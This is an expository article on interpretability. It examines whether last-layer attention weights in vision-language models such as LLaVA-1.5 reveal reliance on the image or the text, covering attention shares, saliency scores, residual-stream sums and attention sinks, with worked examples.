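# Last-layer attention as evidence of what a vision-language model relies on

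## How a vision-language model turns an image and a question into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text. Most current models join an image encoder to a language model, and people use them to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The answer alone does not show whether the model used the image. For example, a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a photograph may have used the photograph or only the text of the question.

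Researchers who want to know what a vision-language model relied on often look at attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input counts when the network mixes information. Many look only at the final layer because they think shallow layers gather information and deep layers predict. Judging that practice requires some knowledge of how the model works, which this section explains using a photograph of a red car on a street and the question "What colour is the car?"

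### From the photograph to a row of vectors

Much of the research on attention uses LLaVA, an open vision-language model with a simple layout. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which combines a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each. The projector then converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. In the first LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix that turns each patch vector into one of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and uses a version of CLIP that takes images of 336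 by 336 pixels. With patches 14 pixels wide, each image becomes 24 rows of 24 patches, which yield 576 vectors called image tokens.

A tokenizer splits the question into words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each question token. The model joins the image and question tokens into one sequence, usually with the image first. The prompt ends with the word "Assistant" and a colon to cue the reply. That colon is the last position of the input, and the model predicts the first token of the answer from that position.

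The developers of LLaVA-1.5 also trained it to answer in a single word or phrase when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. In their example, the prompt asks for the colour of a man's shirt and includes that instruction, and the reply is "Yellow." Short replies suit this kind of analysis because one prediction at one position determines nearly the whole answer.

### Inside one layer

The sequence passes through a stack of decoder layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 40 in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. "Shallow", "middle" and "late" describe relative depth in this stack. "Late" means roughly the final third, so about layers 22 to 32 of 32, while "last" means layer 32 alone. At every depth each position carries a vector, its hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

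$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP block, a small feed-forward network. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state. As a result, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the state after any layer is the initial vector plus every update so far. In a 32-layer model, the final hidden state at the colon is therefore the sum of the initial vector and 64 updates, one of which comes from the last layer's attention block.

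The attention block has several heads that run in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn every position's hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the colon, a head takes the dot product of the colon's query with the key of each position available to it. The head rescales these scores by a fixed factor, and the softmax function turns them into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors. Another matrix returns the result to full length, and the model adds it to the colon's hidden state. A weight of 0.3 on an image token means that the token's value vector makes up 30% of the average. The token's effect on the answer also depends on the value vector itself. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced this architecture, used eight heads per layer, arguing that a single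 head would average together kinds of information that several heads can keep separate.

The MLP block then works on each position separately, so attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The colon at the last position starts as the vector for a colon, which contains nothing about cars or colours, so the information that the car is red has to reach that position through attention at some layer. The architecture doesn't determine which layers move this information or from which positions.

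Language models of this type apply a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Before the softmax, the mask sets every score that points to a later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. When the image comes first, the question tokens can draw on the image tokens, but the image tokens cannot draw on the question. Their hidden states are therefore the same whether the user asks about the car or about the weather. Within the question, "colour" comes before "car" and cannot draw on it, so any search for the patches that show the car has to start from "car" or a later token. Placing the image first is a convention. In the first turn of each training conversation for the original LLaVA, the image was placed before or after the question at random, and image tokens that follow a question can draw on it.

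After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.85 for "red", 0.06 for "maroon" and the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure with the new token in the last position.

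LLaVA's projector is one of several ways to connect an image encoder to a language model. Flamingo brings image features into the language model through extra cross-attention layers, and BLIP-2 uses a separate module called the Q-Former. Older vision-language encoders often kept image and text in two streams that exchanged information in both directions, and many predicted the answer from a dedicated classification token (CLS). These older encoders have no causal mask and don't generate the answer from the last position, so attention results for them don't apply directly to models like LLaVA.

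Some recent models feed image features into the decoder more than once. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) studies nine such checkpoints, including five sizes of Qwen3-VL, which adds further features from the vision encoder to the outputs of its first three decoder layers. In these models, the shallow layers attend to the image while features are still being added to its representation.

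### How to compute an image attention share

A layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B produces hundreds of attention weights per head for the last position alone. Researchers usually reduce them to one figure, the image attention share. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Buried in Textual Debt*, give the formula for a position $i$ at layer $\ell$:

$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_H}{H}, \qquad S_m = \sum_{j \text{ in image}} w_{ij}^{\ell,m}$$

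Here $s_i^{\ell}$ is the image attention share, $w_{ij}^{\ell,m}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $m$, $S_m$ is the sum of that head's weights on image tokens, and $H$ is the number of heads. The share is the average of these sums over all heads. The table shows this calculation for the colon at a single layer, with invented weights and an input cut down to five tokens.

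| | Image token: car | Image token: road | "colour" | "car" | Colon (last position) | Sum on image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.35** |

Averaged over the two heads, the image attention share is 0.35, and text receives the other 0.65. The average doesn't show that head 1 attends mostly to the image and head 2 hardly at all, since two heads that each gave the image 0.35 would produce the same figure. The text share includes attention to the colon, which comes from the prompt template, not the user's question. With 576 image tokens instead of two, the same 0.35 would mean a far smaller average weight on each.

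Published figures for the share of attention given to the image differ in what they average over. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, divide attention at each layer among image, query and previously generated tokens, and average over all the tokens of a generated description. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) uses a similar division but pools all layers into one number, so it cannot show differences between layers. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) keeps every head and layer separate and takes only the weights from the last text token to the image tokens. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) weights heads and text tokens in proportion to their estimated effect on the output, rather than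 equally. A statement that "the model gives 35% of its attention to the image" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the layer, the positions that attend and the treatment of heads.

### What it means to rely on the image

Modality reliance is how much the answer would change if someone changed or removed the content of one modality. If recoloring a red car blue in the photograph changes the answer from "red" to "blue", the answer relied on the image. An answer that stays "red" for cars of every color did not rely on the image, regardless of the attention weights.

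This can be tested without access to the inside of the model. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the image tokens on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images. Du and colleagues instead recoloured single objects from red to blue in 64 photographs, two objects in each, and asked for the object's colour. When only the features at the input of the language model came from the recoloured photograph, 65–74% of the answers changed in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. They aimed to compare the points at which image features enter the model, but their test puts the car example into practice. Removing the image and altering it can give different results, because a model may guess correctly without an image and still answer according to the image when it has one.

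An attention share describes a mixing step at one layer, while modality reliance describes how the output depends on the input. Papers sometimes conflate the two. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes a larger weight as a sign that the current layer relies more heavily on that token, and infers that more important features should generally have larger weights. Even if that held for each layer, one layer's weights would not be enough to show what the whole answer relies on, because that layer's update is added to a total built up by many others. *When Language Overrules* is more careful, and calls its attention statistics diagnostic rather than causal measures of a modality's importance.

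### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for reading modality from last-layer attention combines three claims:

1. Late layers settle the answer.
2. Late attention carries the information that settles it.
3. The last layer's split of attention between image and text shows which modality the answer relied on.

Each can be true while the next is false.

Suppose that by layer 20 of 32 the last position has already received the colour of the car, that "red" and "maroon" are close rivals, and that the MLP blocks of the late layers then push "red" ahead. The late layers have settled the answer without late attention supplying the information that decided it. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026), a study of pictures that people can see in two ways, reports something close to this in experiments that include the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention, mostly to image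 tokens, contributed strongly to the output scores in layers 20–26. In the final layers, the MLP blocks made both positive and negative contributions, which the study interprets as a late adjustment of the prediction. This kind of attribution measures what each block adds to the scores, but not what would happen without the block. Kaduri and colleagues addressed that question by blocking attention in the 80-layer InternVL2-76B, and concluded that late layers add only marginally to the flow from image to text.

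Now suppose that late attention does carry the deciding information. The colon may draw it from the question token "car", whose hidden state has already taken up "red" from the image patches at a middle layer. The last layer could then put 90% of its attention on text although the answer depends entirely on the photograph. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) describe such a pattern at the last of 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They estimated that roughly 82% of the information that predicts the answer was available only from the question tokens' hidden states, and about 6% only from the image tokens'. They call the larger part "language-unique", but their method assigns information to a modality by the position that holds it, and they interpret much of this part as visual evidence that moved into the question tokens at earlier layers. They also estimated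 the percentages from heavily compressed hidden states, and present them as a proxy rather than an exact decomposition.

The third claim can also fail for a simpler reason. Late attention might transfer the colour information at layer 24 and do nothing useful at layer 32, in which case the last layer's weights would describe a step that did not matter to the answer.

A high image share can mislead too, since attention can fall on image tokens that contribute little to the answer. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 1–2 barely changed performance. It also found that the most attended image tokens in the shallow layers stayed the same whatever the instruction. The masking experiment does not establish how last-layer weights behave, because it tested only the first two layers, but it does show that a large attention weight does not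 always mean a large effect.

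## Where the idea that shallow layers gather and deep layers predict comes from

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out this division of labour between shallow and deep layers in text-only language models. The study was about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The tasks were classification tasks. A prompt for judging film reviews might read: "Review: A dull film. Sentiment: Negative. Review: I loved it. Sentiment: Positive. Review: A warm, funny story. Sentiment:". The words "Negative" and "Positive" in the solved examples are the label words. The final colon is the last position, from which the model predicts the label for the third review.

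Their main model was GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used four datasets: SST-2 (film review sentiment), TREC (question types), AGNews (news topics) and EmoC (dialogue emotions). Each prompt contained one solved example per class, and the results are averages over five random seeds with 1,000 test inputs.

### A score built from attention and gradients

Attention weights alone were not the measure. For each pair of positions, Wang and colleagues multiplied the attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, meaning the rate at which the prediction error changes as the weight changes. In the notation of the previous section, the saliency of the link from position $j$ to position $i$ at layer $\ell$ is:

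$$I_\ell(i,j) = \left| \sum_{m} w_{ij}^{\ell,m} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}^{\ell,m}} \right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss and the sum runs over the heads $m$. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if that attention weight fell to zero. A weight of 0.6 with a gradient of zero scores 0, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.2. Ranking tokens by saliency can therefore give a different order than ranking them by attention.

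They then averaged the saliency over three groups of links at every layer.

| Measure | Links it averages | Example from the film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{wp}$ | From the preceding text to a label word | From "dull" to "Negative" |
| $S_{pq}$ | From the label words to the last position | From "Negative" to the final colon |
| $S_{ww}$ | All other links | From "warm" to "story" |

$S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ was low in the shallow layers, but $S_{pq}$ became the largest of the three in the deep layers. This pattern appeared on all four datasets and led to two hypotheses. The first is that label words gather information from the examples in shallow layers. The second is that the model extracts that information from the label words in deep layers to form its prediction.

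Part of the contrast follows from the architecture. At layer 48 of 48, information that a label word takes in cannot reach the last position, because no attention step remains to carry it there. The loss depends only on the prediction at the last position, so the gradient for links into label words is zero, and so is $S_{wp}$, whatever the model has learned. Comparing gathering with extraction is informative in the middle of the network, where both are possible, but not at the last layer, where only extraction can affect the loss.

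### Blocking the shallow half

To test the first hypothesis, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from label words to all earlier tokens in either the first five layers or the last five, so that no information from the examples could reach the label words in those layers. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen non-label words. They ran the test on GPT2-XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and measured how often the output label stayed the same and how much the five most probable next words overlapped with the original five.

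Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output markedly, while isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random words instead, made almost no difference. For one news item, the model still answered "World" when the label words were isolated in the first five layers, but the runners-up changed from words such as "Technology" and "Politics" to a mixture that included "The", "Google" and "A".

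This is good evidence that the early gathering matters. It leaves the second hypothesis largely untested, because the blocked links lead into the label words, not from them to the last position. The weak effect of late blocking is also unsurprising, since information that enters a label word in the last five layers has little or no chance to move further.

### Correlation in the deep half

Wang and colleagues used correlation to test the second hypothesis. At each layer, they treated the last position's attention to the label words as classifier scores. More attention to "Positive" than to "Negative" counted as a prediction that the model would output "Positive". They compared these predictions with the model's actual outputs using AUC-ROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For this test, they summed the attention weights over heads and did not use the gradients.

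The AUC approached 0.8 in the deep layers, averaged over the four datasets. To describe how the predictive signal built up with depth, they added the excess over chance layer by layer:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} (\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5)}$$

$N$ is the number of layers, so $R_\ell$ ends at 1. $R_\ell$ stayed negligible through the shallow layers and rose mainly across the middle and later ones. It is a running total of correlations, so it does not show what would happen if a layer were removed, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the contribution of the first $\ell$ layers to the prediction. The causal order could also be reversed. If the hidden state at the final colon already favours "Positive" by the middle of the network, its query may match the key of "Positive" more closely in later layers, and the high weight would then result from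 an answer that had already formed.

Two practical applications in the same paper add some causal evidence. In one, the researchers used four extra labelled samples per class to learn multipliers for the last position's attention to each label word, in every head and layer. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Changing attention to label words can therefore change the output, but the multipliers were applied in all layers at once, so the result doesn't show that the deep layers produced the gain.

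In the other test, they replaced the solved examples with the stored hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J then gave the same label as with the full examples 89% of the time, compared with 71% for the best of 20 random choices of other words plus the formatting. Label words seem to hold much of what the model needs from the examples, although their states were not enough without the formatting. This test also used hidden states from every layer.

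All these comparisons are with the model's own output, which was often wrong. On EmoC, GPT2-XL was right 15% of the time with one example per class, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four labels. An account of how the model reached its output can still be correct when the output is wrong, but it describes how a weak classifier works. Later tests on the larger LLaMA-33B, which reached 83% accuracy on SST-2 with "A" and "B" as labels, showed a similar division between shallow and deep layers.

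### How much of the network counts as deep

In this study, "deep" covers about half the model. Wang and colleagues define it in a footnote to include the layers around the midpoint, for example layers 25–48 of 48 in GPT2-XL. They also use "last" to mean "deep" there, so a reader could easily mistake a claim about 24 layers for one about the end of the network.

If layers 25–48 each had an AUC of 0.8 and every earlier layer had 0.5, each deep layer would contribute 0.3 above the 0.5 baseline, for a total of 7.2. The last layer would then account for about 4% of the signal. The real curve is less regular, but a result spread over many layers gives no reason to single out the last one.

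The tokens also differ from those in a question about a photograph. "What colour is the car?" comes with no solved examples or list of possible answers, so nothing in it corresponds exactly to a label word. Wang and colleagues studied only classification, and their inputs contained no images.

### Reading modality from attention before 2023

Three years earlier, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) had compared the attention weights on image and text for a different reason. In *Behind the Scene*, they studied UNITER-base, one of the older encoders with a classification token ([CLS]) and no causal mask. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each and processes image regions and caption words in one sequence. Later applications use the final hidden state of [CLS] as a joint summary of image and text, so Cao and colleagues reasoned that the token's attention to each modality could indicate which one dominates.

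Their modality importance score for a layer is the share of attention from [CLS], instead of from the last position, to each modality. They left out the weights on [CLS] itself and on the separator token [SEP], so the image and text scores do not sum to 1.

On photographs and captions from the Flickr30k Entities dataset, text scored higher than the image on average, and the gap was widest in the intermediate layers. Cao and colleagues concluded that the model relies more on text when it makes decisions. But the model had no question to answer in this probe, and they did not alter the image or the caption to see what changed. They based their conclusion on all the layers, with a chart of all 144 heads, and did not treat the last layer as special.

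Another experiment in the paper suggests a problem with using late layers to judge which modality a model relies on. At each layer, the researchers sorted the hidden states into two clusters and measured how well these matched the true division between image and text, with 1 meaning a perfect match. From the first to the last of UNITER's 12 layers, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.20 on Flickr30k and from 0.25 to 0.16 on Visual Genome. Cao and colleagues interpret this weaker separation as deeper fusion of the modalities. If they are right, late attention to a caption word may draw on content from the photograph. The trend depends on the model's design, though. In LXMERT, which keeps separate parameters for image and text, the match became closer over most of the layers that combine the two.

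*A Comparison of Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models for Multimodal Representation Learning* (Li, Wang and Luo, 2020) applied the same score to chest X-rays and their written reports. In VisualBERT, a similar encoder with 12 layers, [CLS] again gave more attention to text, especially at intermediate layers. The image score rose from 0.007 at layer 2 to 0.254 at layer 7 and was back down to 0.075 at layer 11, so a result from a single layer would depend heavily on which layer was chosen.

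Heavy use of text was plausible even without the attention scores, because automatic tools had derived the correct findings from the same reports that the model received as input. ClinicalBERT, which received only the reports, reached an average AUC of 0.974 on these data, compared with 0.987 for VisualBERT, which received both the reports and the X-rays. This comparison is better evidence of what the task requires than the attention scores are.

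### From deep layers to the last layer

Researchers later used the shallow-and-deep view as a reason to examine only one layer. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to sort the samples in misinformation benchmarks by whether the image, the text or only the two together reveal that a post is false. For one of their three measures, modality flow, they applied Wang and colleagues' saliency score to MiniCPM-V 2.6, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model they had fine-tuned to detect misinformation.

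They computed the score only at the last attention layer. They wrote that shallow layers mainly aggregate and analyse token information, whereas "deep layers leverage token information for prediction". They cited no source for that sentence, although they credited Wang and colleagues with the saliency score just before it.

The calculation adds up the saliency from all image tokens to the output position, which they call $S_{it}$, and from all text tokens, $S_{tt}$. The image's portion of the flow is then:

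$$F_{\text{image}} = \frac{S_{it}}{S_{it} + S_{tt}}$$

A sample counts as balanced if its image and text portions differ by less than 25 percentage points. It therefore counts as image-biased only if the image's portion is above 62.5%, and as text-biased only if that portion is below 37.5%. The first author labelled 20 samples by hand to choose the 25-point threshold.

The earlier finding weighs against this use of it. In the film-review prompt, the evidence comes from the reviews, but by the deep layers it has collected in the label words, and the last position draws on it there. Deep attention therefore shows where information is stored, which may not be where it came from. With a photograph, the information could be stored in the question tokens, and last-layer saliency would then attribute information from the image to the text. Adding gradients does not solve this, because the gradient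 applies to the link at that layer and not to how the hidden state it draws on was formed.

### Modality flow against human labels

Lin and colleagues compared their measures with human judgments on 300 samples each from Fakeddit, a benchmark drawn from Reddit, and MMFakeBench, a synthetic benchmark. They also tried using the average or maximum saliency per token instead of the sum. The table gives the percentage of samples in each category.

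| Benchmark | Method | Image-biased | Balanced | Text-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | Human labels | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Fakeddit | Flow, sum | 13 | 52 | 35 |
| Fakeddit | Flow, average | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Fakeddit | Flow, maximum | 9 | 23 | 68 |
| MMFakeBench | Human labels | 13 | 74 | 13 |
| MMFakeBench | Flow, sum | 4 | 67 | 29 |
| MMFakeBench | Flow, average | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MMFakeBench | Flow, maximum | 3 | 33 | 64 |

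With the same model and layer, a benchmark can appear mostly balanced or almost entirely text-biased, depending on how the saliency is combined. Lin and colleagues call the results for the average and the maximum highly unreasonable. They point out that an image contributes many background tokens, which pull its average down. That is a fair reason to prefer the sum, but many small contributions from the background can inflate the image's total.

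Even with the sum, modality flow matched the human labels on only 65.7% of the Fakeddit samples and 50.3% of the MMFakeBench samples. Labeling every sample balanced would have matched about 75% and 74%. On Fakeddit, the measure found some of the biased samples that this rule would miss. On MMFakeBench, annotators gave the same label to none of the samples it labeled image-biased and to only 12.5% of those it labeled text-biased.

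Modality flow was more useful when combined with two other measures. One is modality benefit, which compares detectors that see the image, the text or both, and the other is a causal measure that replaces parts of the input with blanks. A vote among all three agreed with the annotators on 79.3% and 83.3% of samples, compared with 70.0% and 73.0% without modality flow.

The failures and gains do not establish whether the last layer shows what the model relied on. The annotators rated how much the image or the text helped them judge a post, but a model may use different clues in the same post. Lin and colleagues varied the threshold, how tokens were combined and the saliency method, but not the layer, so their results cannot show that the last layer was a better choice than layer 15 or an average over all layers.

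### Other ways to carry the idea over to images

Similar tools can use more than one layer. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) applies the same saliency formula to multimodal models layer by layer, on 500 samples from POPE, a test for objects that a model wrongly claims to see. It reports too little flow from image tokens and unusually high attention to the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the user's input. Modality flow compares only image and text tokens, so its result would not show heavy attention to the system prompt. *GLIMPSE* (2025) also weights attention by gradients, but it combines the maps from all layers and includes a term for depth.

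The multimodal version of the shallow-and-deep view also makes last-layer attention harder to interpret. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) divides the network into perception layers, where attention favours image tokens, and later reasoning layers, where it shifts towards text. If a model works this way, its last layer will favour text even when the answer depends on the photograph. A high text share there would be normal, so it could not by itself show that the answer did not depend on the image. Differences between inputs at that layer might still be informative, but they would have to be compared with the layer's usual text share.

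Studies of where attention falls within the image also use "deep" for a range of layers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) gives layers 16–26 as its example of deeper layers that focus on the relevant evidence. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) mapped attention from the last query token for 100 photographs. It describes attention leaving the relevant regions towards the final layers and returning to the background patterns seen in the initial layers. In one large model with 80 layers, blocking experiments place the important layers even earlier relative to the model's depth. Kaduri and colleagues found that its image descriptions stayed about as accurate when they blocked attention to the image in every layer except 20–40.

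## What a last-layer attention weight can and cannot measure

Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so the score of each possible next word is a sum of the layers' contributions. The last layer's attention weights describe only a small part of that sum.

### The answer's score as a sum

For the last position $n$ in a model with $L$ layers, the score of a word $t$ is:

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}\left(h_n^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_n^{\ell} + f_n^{\ell}\right)\right)$$

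Here $u_t$ is the output vector for $t$, the part of the output matrix that belongs to that word, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. In LLaMA-type language models, such as the one in LLaVA-1.5, the normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. With those constants folded into the output vectors, and with $d = u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{blue}}$, the lead of "red" over "blue" is:

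$$z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(d \cdot h_n^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d \cdot a_n^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d \cdot f_n^{\ell}\right)$$

With 32 layers, this sum has 65 terms, and the last layer's attention supplies one of them. The image attention share at that layer measures how much of the attention weight in that term went to image tokens. It does not measure the term's size or what the other 64 terms contributed. The sum is exact for a finished run, but dropping a term from it only approximates what would happen without that term, because $\sigma$ depends on all of them.

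An MLP block also follows the last attention block and takes its output as input, so $f_n^{L}$ depends on $a_n^{L}$. The MLP can strengthen or cancel what attention has just added. Jha and Kim (2026), in *CAPA*, measured how much each MLP block changes the direction of the hidden state, using the cosine similarity between the states before and after it, where 1 means no change. On 500 photographs, the similarity stayed above 0.96 for image tokens in most layers, and came close to that for text tokens in the deeper layers. In the final layer it dropped clearly for both. These averages cover many tokens and don't isolate the last position, but they give no reason to assume that the final MLP leaves the attention output unchanged.

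The attention term can itself be written as a sum over positions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this form:

$$a_n^{L} = \sum_{j} \sum_{m} w_{nj}^{L,m} \, v_j^{m}$$

Head $m$ produces the vector $v_j^m$ by applying its value and output matrices to the state of position $j$ after layer $L-1$. Position $j$ therefore adds $\sum_m w_{nj}^{L,m} (d \cdot v_j^m)/\sigma$ to the lead of "red". Each head's contribution depends on the length and direction of $v_j^m$ as well as on the attention weight. A vector at right angles to $d$ adds nothing to the lead at any weight, and one that points opposite to $d$ shifts the lead towards "blue".

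### An answer that needs the photograph and a share of 10%

A hypothetical example shows how far the attention share and modality reliance can diverge. The last layer has one head, $\sigma$ is fixed, and there is no final MLP. The text of the question slightly favours "blue". Earlier layers have brought evidence from the photograph to the last position. In the last layer, that position places 0.9 of its attention on the question token "car", which received the colour information from the image at a middle layer, and 0.1 on the image tokens.

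| Part of the lead of "red" over "blue" | Normal run | Last-layer attention to the image blocked | Image removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior from the text | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Image evidence already in the hidden state | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Last-layer attention to "car" | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Last-layer attention to image tokens | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2.45** | **2.5** | **−0.5** |

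The answer depends on the photograph, even though 90% of last-layer attention goes to text and only 10% to the image. Without the photograph, the lead falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes "blue". The photograph contributed 2.95 to the lead, and less than 2% of that came through last-layer attention to image tokens.

Blocking that attention raises the lead slightly, because the softmax shifts the freed weight to "car", whose vector contributes more to the lead. Without renormalisation the lead would be 2.4. If the researcher blocked "car" instead and all the weight went to the image tokens, the lead would be 2.0. The answer is "red" in all three cases. No split of the last layer's attention between these two sources can change the answer in this example, although the answer depends entirely on the image.

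A blocking experiment that leaves the answers unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* that other pathways may compensate in their own blocking experiments, so a loss of zero does not show that the image information is absent or unused.

Conversely, an image can receive 90% of the attention while supplying no evidence. Suppose the text alone favours "red" by 1.5 and the hidden state holds no evidence from the photograph. The last position gives 0.9 of its attention to a patch of road whose vector adds nothing to the lead, and 0.1 to a question token whose vector adds 0.5. The lead is 1.5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.55. Blocking the patch would raise the question token's weight to 1 and the lead to 2.0, and the answer would stay "red". The lead changes only because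 the patch had been taking up weight, so a measurable effect of blocking does not prove that the blocked token held evidence.

### Rows that the output never reads

Every position in the last layer has its own row of attention weights, but the next token depends only on the last position's row. Information that the question token "colour" takes up at layer 32 cannot reach the last position, as with the label words at the last layer of GPT2-XL. It does not affect later tokens in the reply either, because each new position computes its last-layer attention from the layer-31 outputs of earlier positions.

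An unused row, such as the one at "colour", helped predict the next word during language-model training, but it has no part in predicting the answer.

Some attention statistics average over all text positions, even though only the last position's attention can affect the answer at the last layer. If a prompt has 40 text positions after the image, and the first 39 each give the image 0.5 of their last-layer attention while the last gives it 0.1, the average share is 0.49. The same average would be easier to defend at layer 20, because the twelve later layers could still use what the other positions took up from the image.

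### Attention sinks and the length of the value vector

A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and much of the weight may then fall on an attention sink, like the patch of road in the example. This is known to happen in BERT, a text encoder with a separator token, [SEP], in every input. Earlier work found that [SEP] receives a great deal of attention and that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions.

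Kobayashi and colleagues explained how both can be true. They ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared the attention weight with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert w_{ij} v_j \rVert$. [SEP], the classification token and punctuation had high attention weights, but their weighted vectors were short, so they contributed little. For [SEP], the attention weight and the length of the unweighted vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, which means that the vector tended to be shorter in heads that gave [SEP] more attention.

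For ordinary words the same correlation was −0.06, and within a head the vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. So a weight is a tolerable guide to size for most tokens but a poor one for sinks. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed almost no such pattern. Questions about pictures consist largely of common words such as "what", "is" and "the", so if vision-language models behave like BERT in this respect, the text share of attention overstates what those words contribute.

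Image tokens can be sinks too. Kang and colleagues (2025) identified visual attention sinks by unusually large values in a few specific coordinates of the hidden state. Jha and Kim applied this criterion, with a threshold of 20, to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and then computed how much each image token adds to the hidden state:

$$C_j = \left\lVert \sum_{m} w_{nj}^{m} \, v_j^{m} \right\rVert$$

Jha and Kim divide the sinks into two groups. The "probability dumps" had large weights but negligible contributions. The "structural anchors" added long vectors, and removing them badly damaged the model's representations, according to their analysis. A researcher who deletes every visual sink before computing an image share would therefore discard some tokens that matter.

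Their pruning results support using the vector as well as the weight. They removed image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B early in the network and measured accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. Accuracy fell from 48.6% to 42.6% when they chose which tokens to keep by attention score, but only to 46.7% when they chose by $C_j$. The gap was much smaller on most other benchmarks, and choosing tokens to delete is a different task from judging modality reliance.

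Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, also weighted attention in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 by vector length. The weighted attention from the last text token was still far higher to the first five tokens, which they describe as visual, than to any others. So weighting by length does not remove everything that looks like a sink. They also report that the weighted attention drops suddenly in the last few layers.

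The location of an attention sink can determine whether a model appears to rely more on text or on the image. Suppose the last position gives 0.6 of its attention to a sink in the system prompt, 0.3 to the question and 0.1 to the image. The image share is 10%, or 25% if the researcher excludes the sink. If the sink were an image patch instead, the image share would be 70%, even with all the other weights unchanged.

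Vector length accounts for the size of a token's contribution but not its direction. A long vector may raise the score of "blue" relative to "red", or change neither colour's lead, and two long vectors may cancel each other. Measuring how much a token contributes to the lead of "red" over "blue" requires projecting its vector onto $d$, as in the formula for the lead. Even this projection attributes to "car" evidence that came from the photograph.

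### The dispute over attention as explanation

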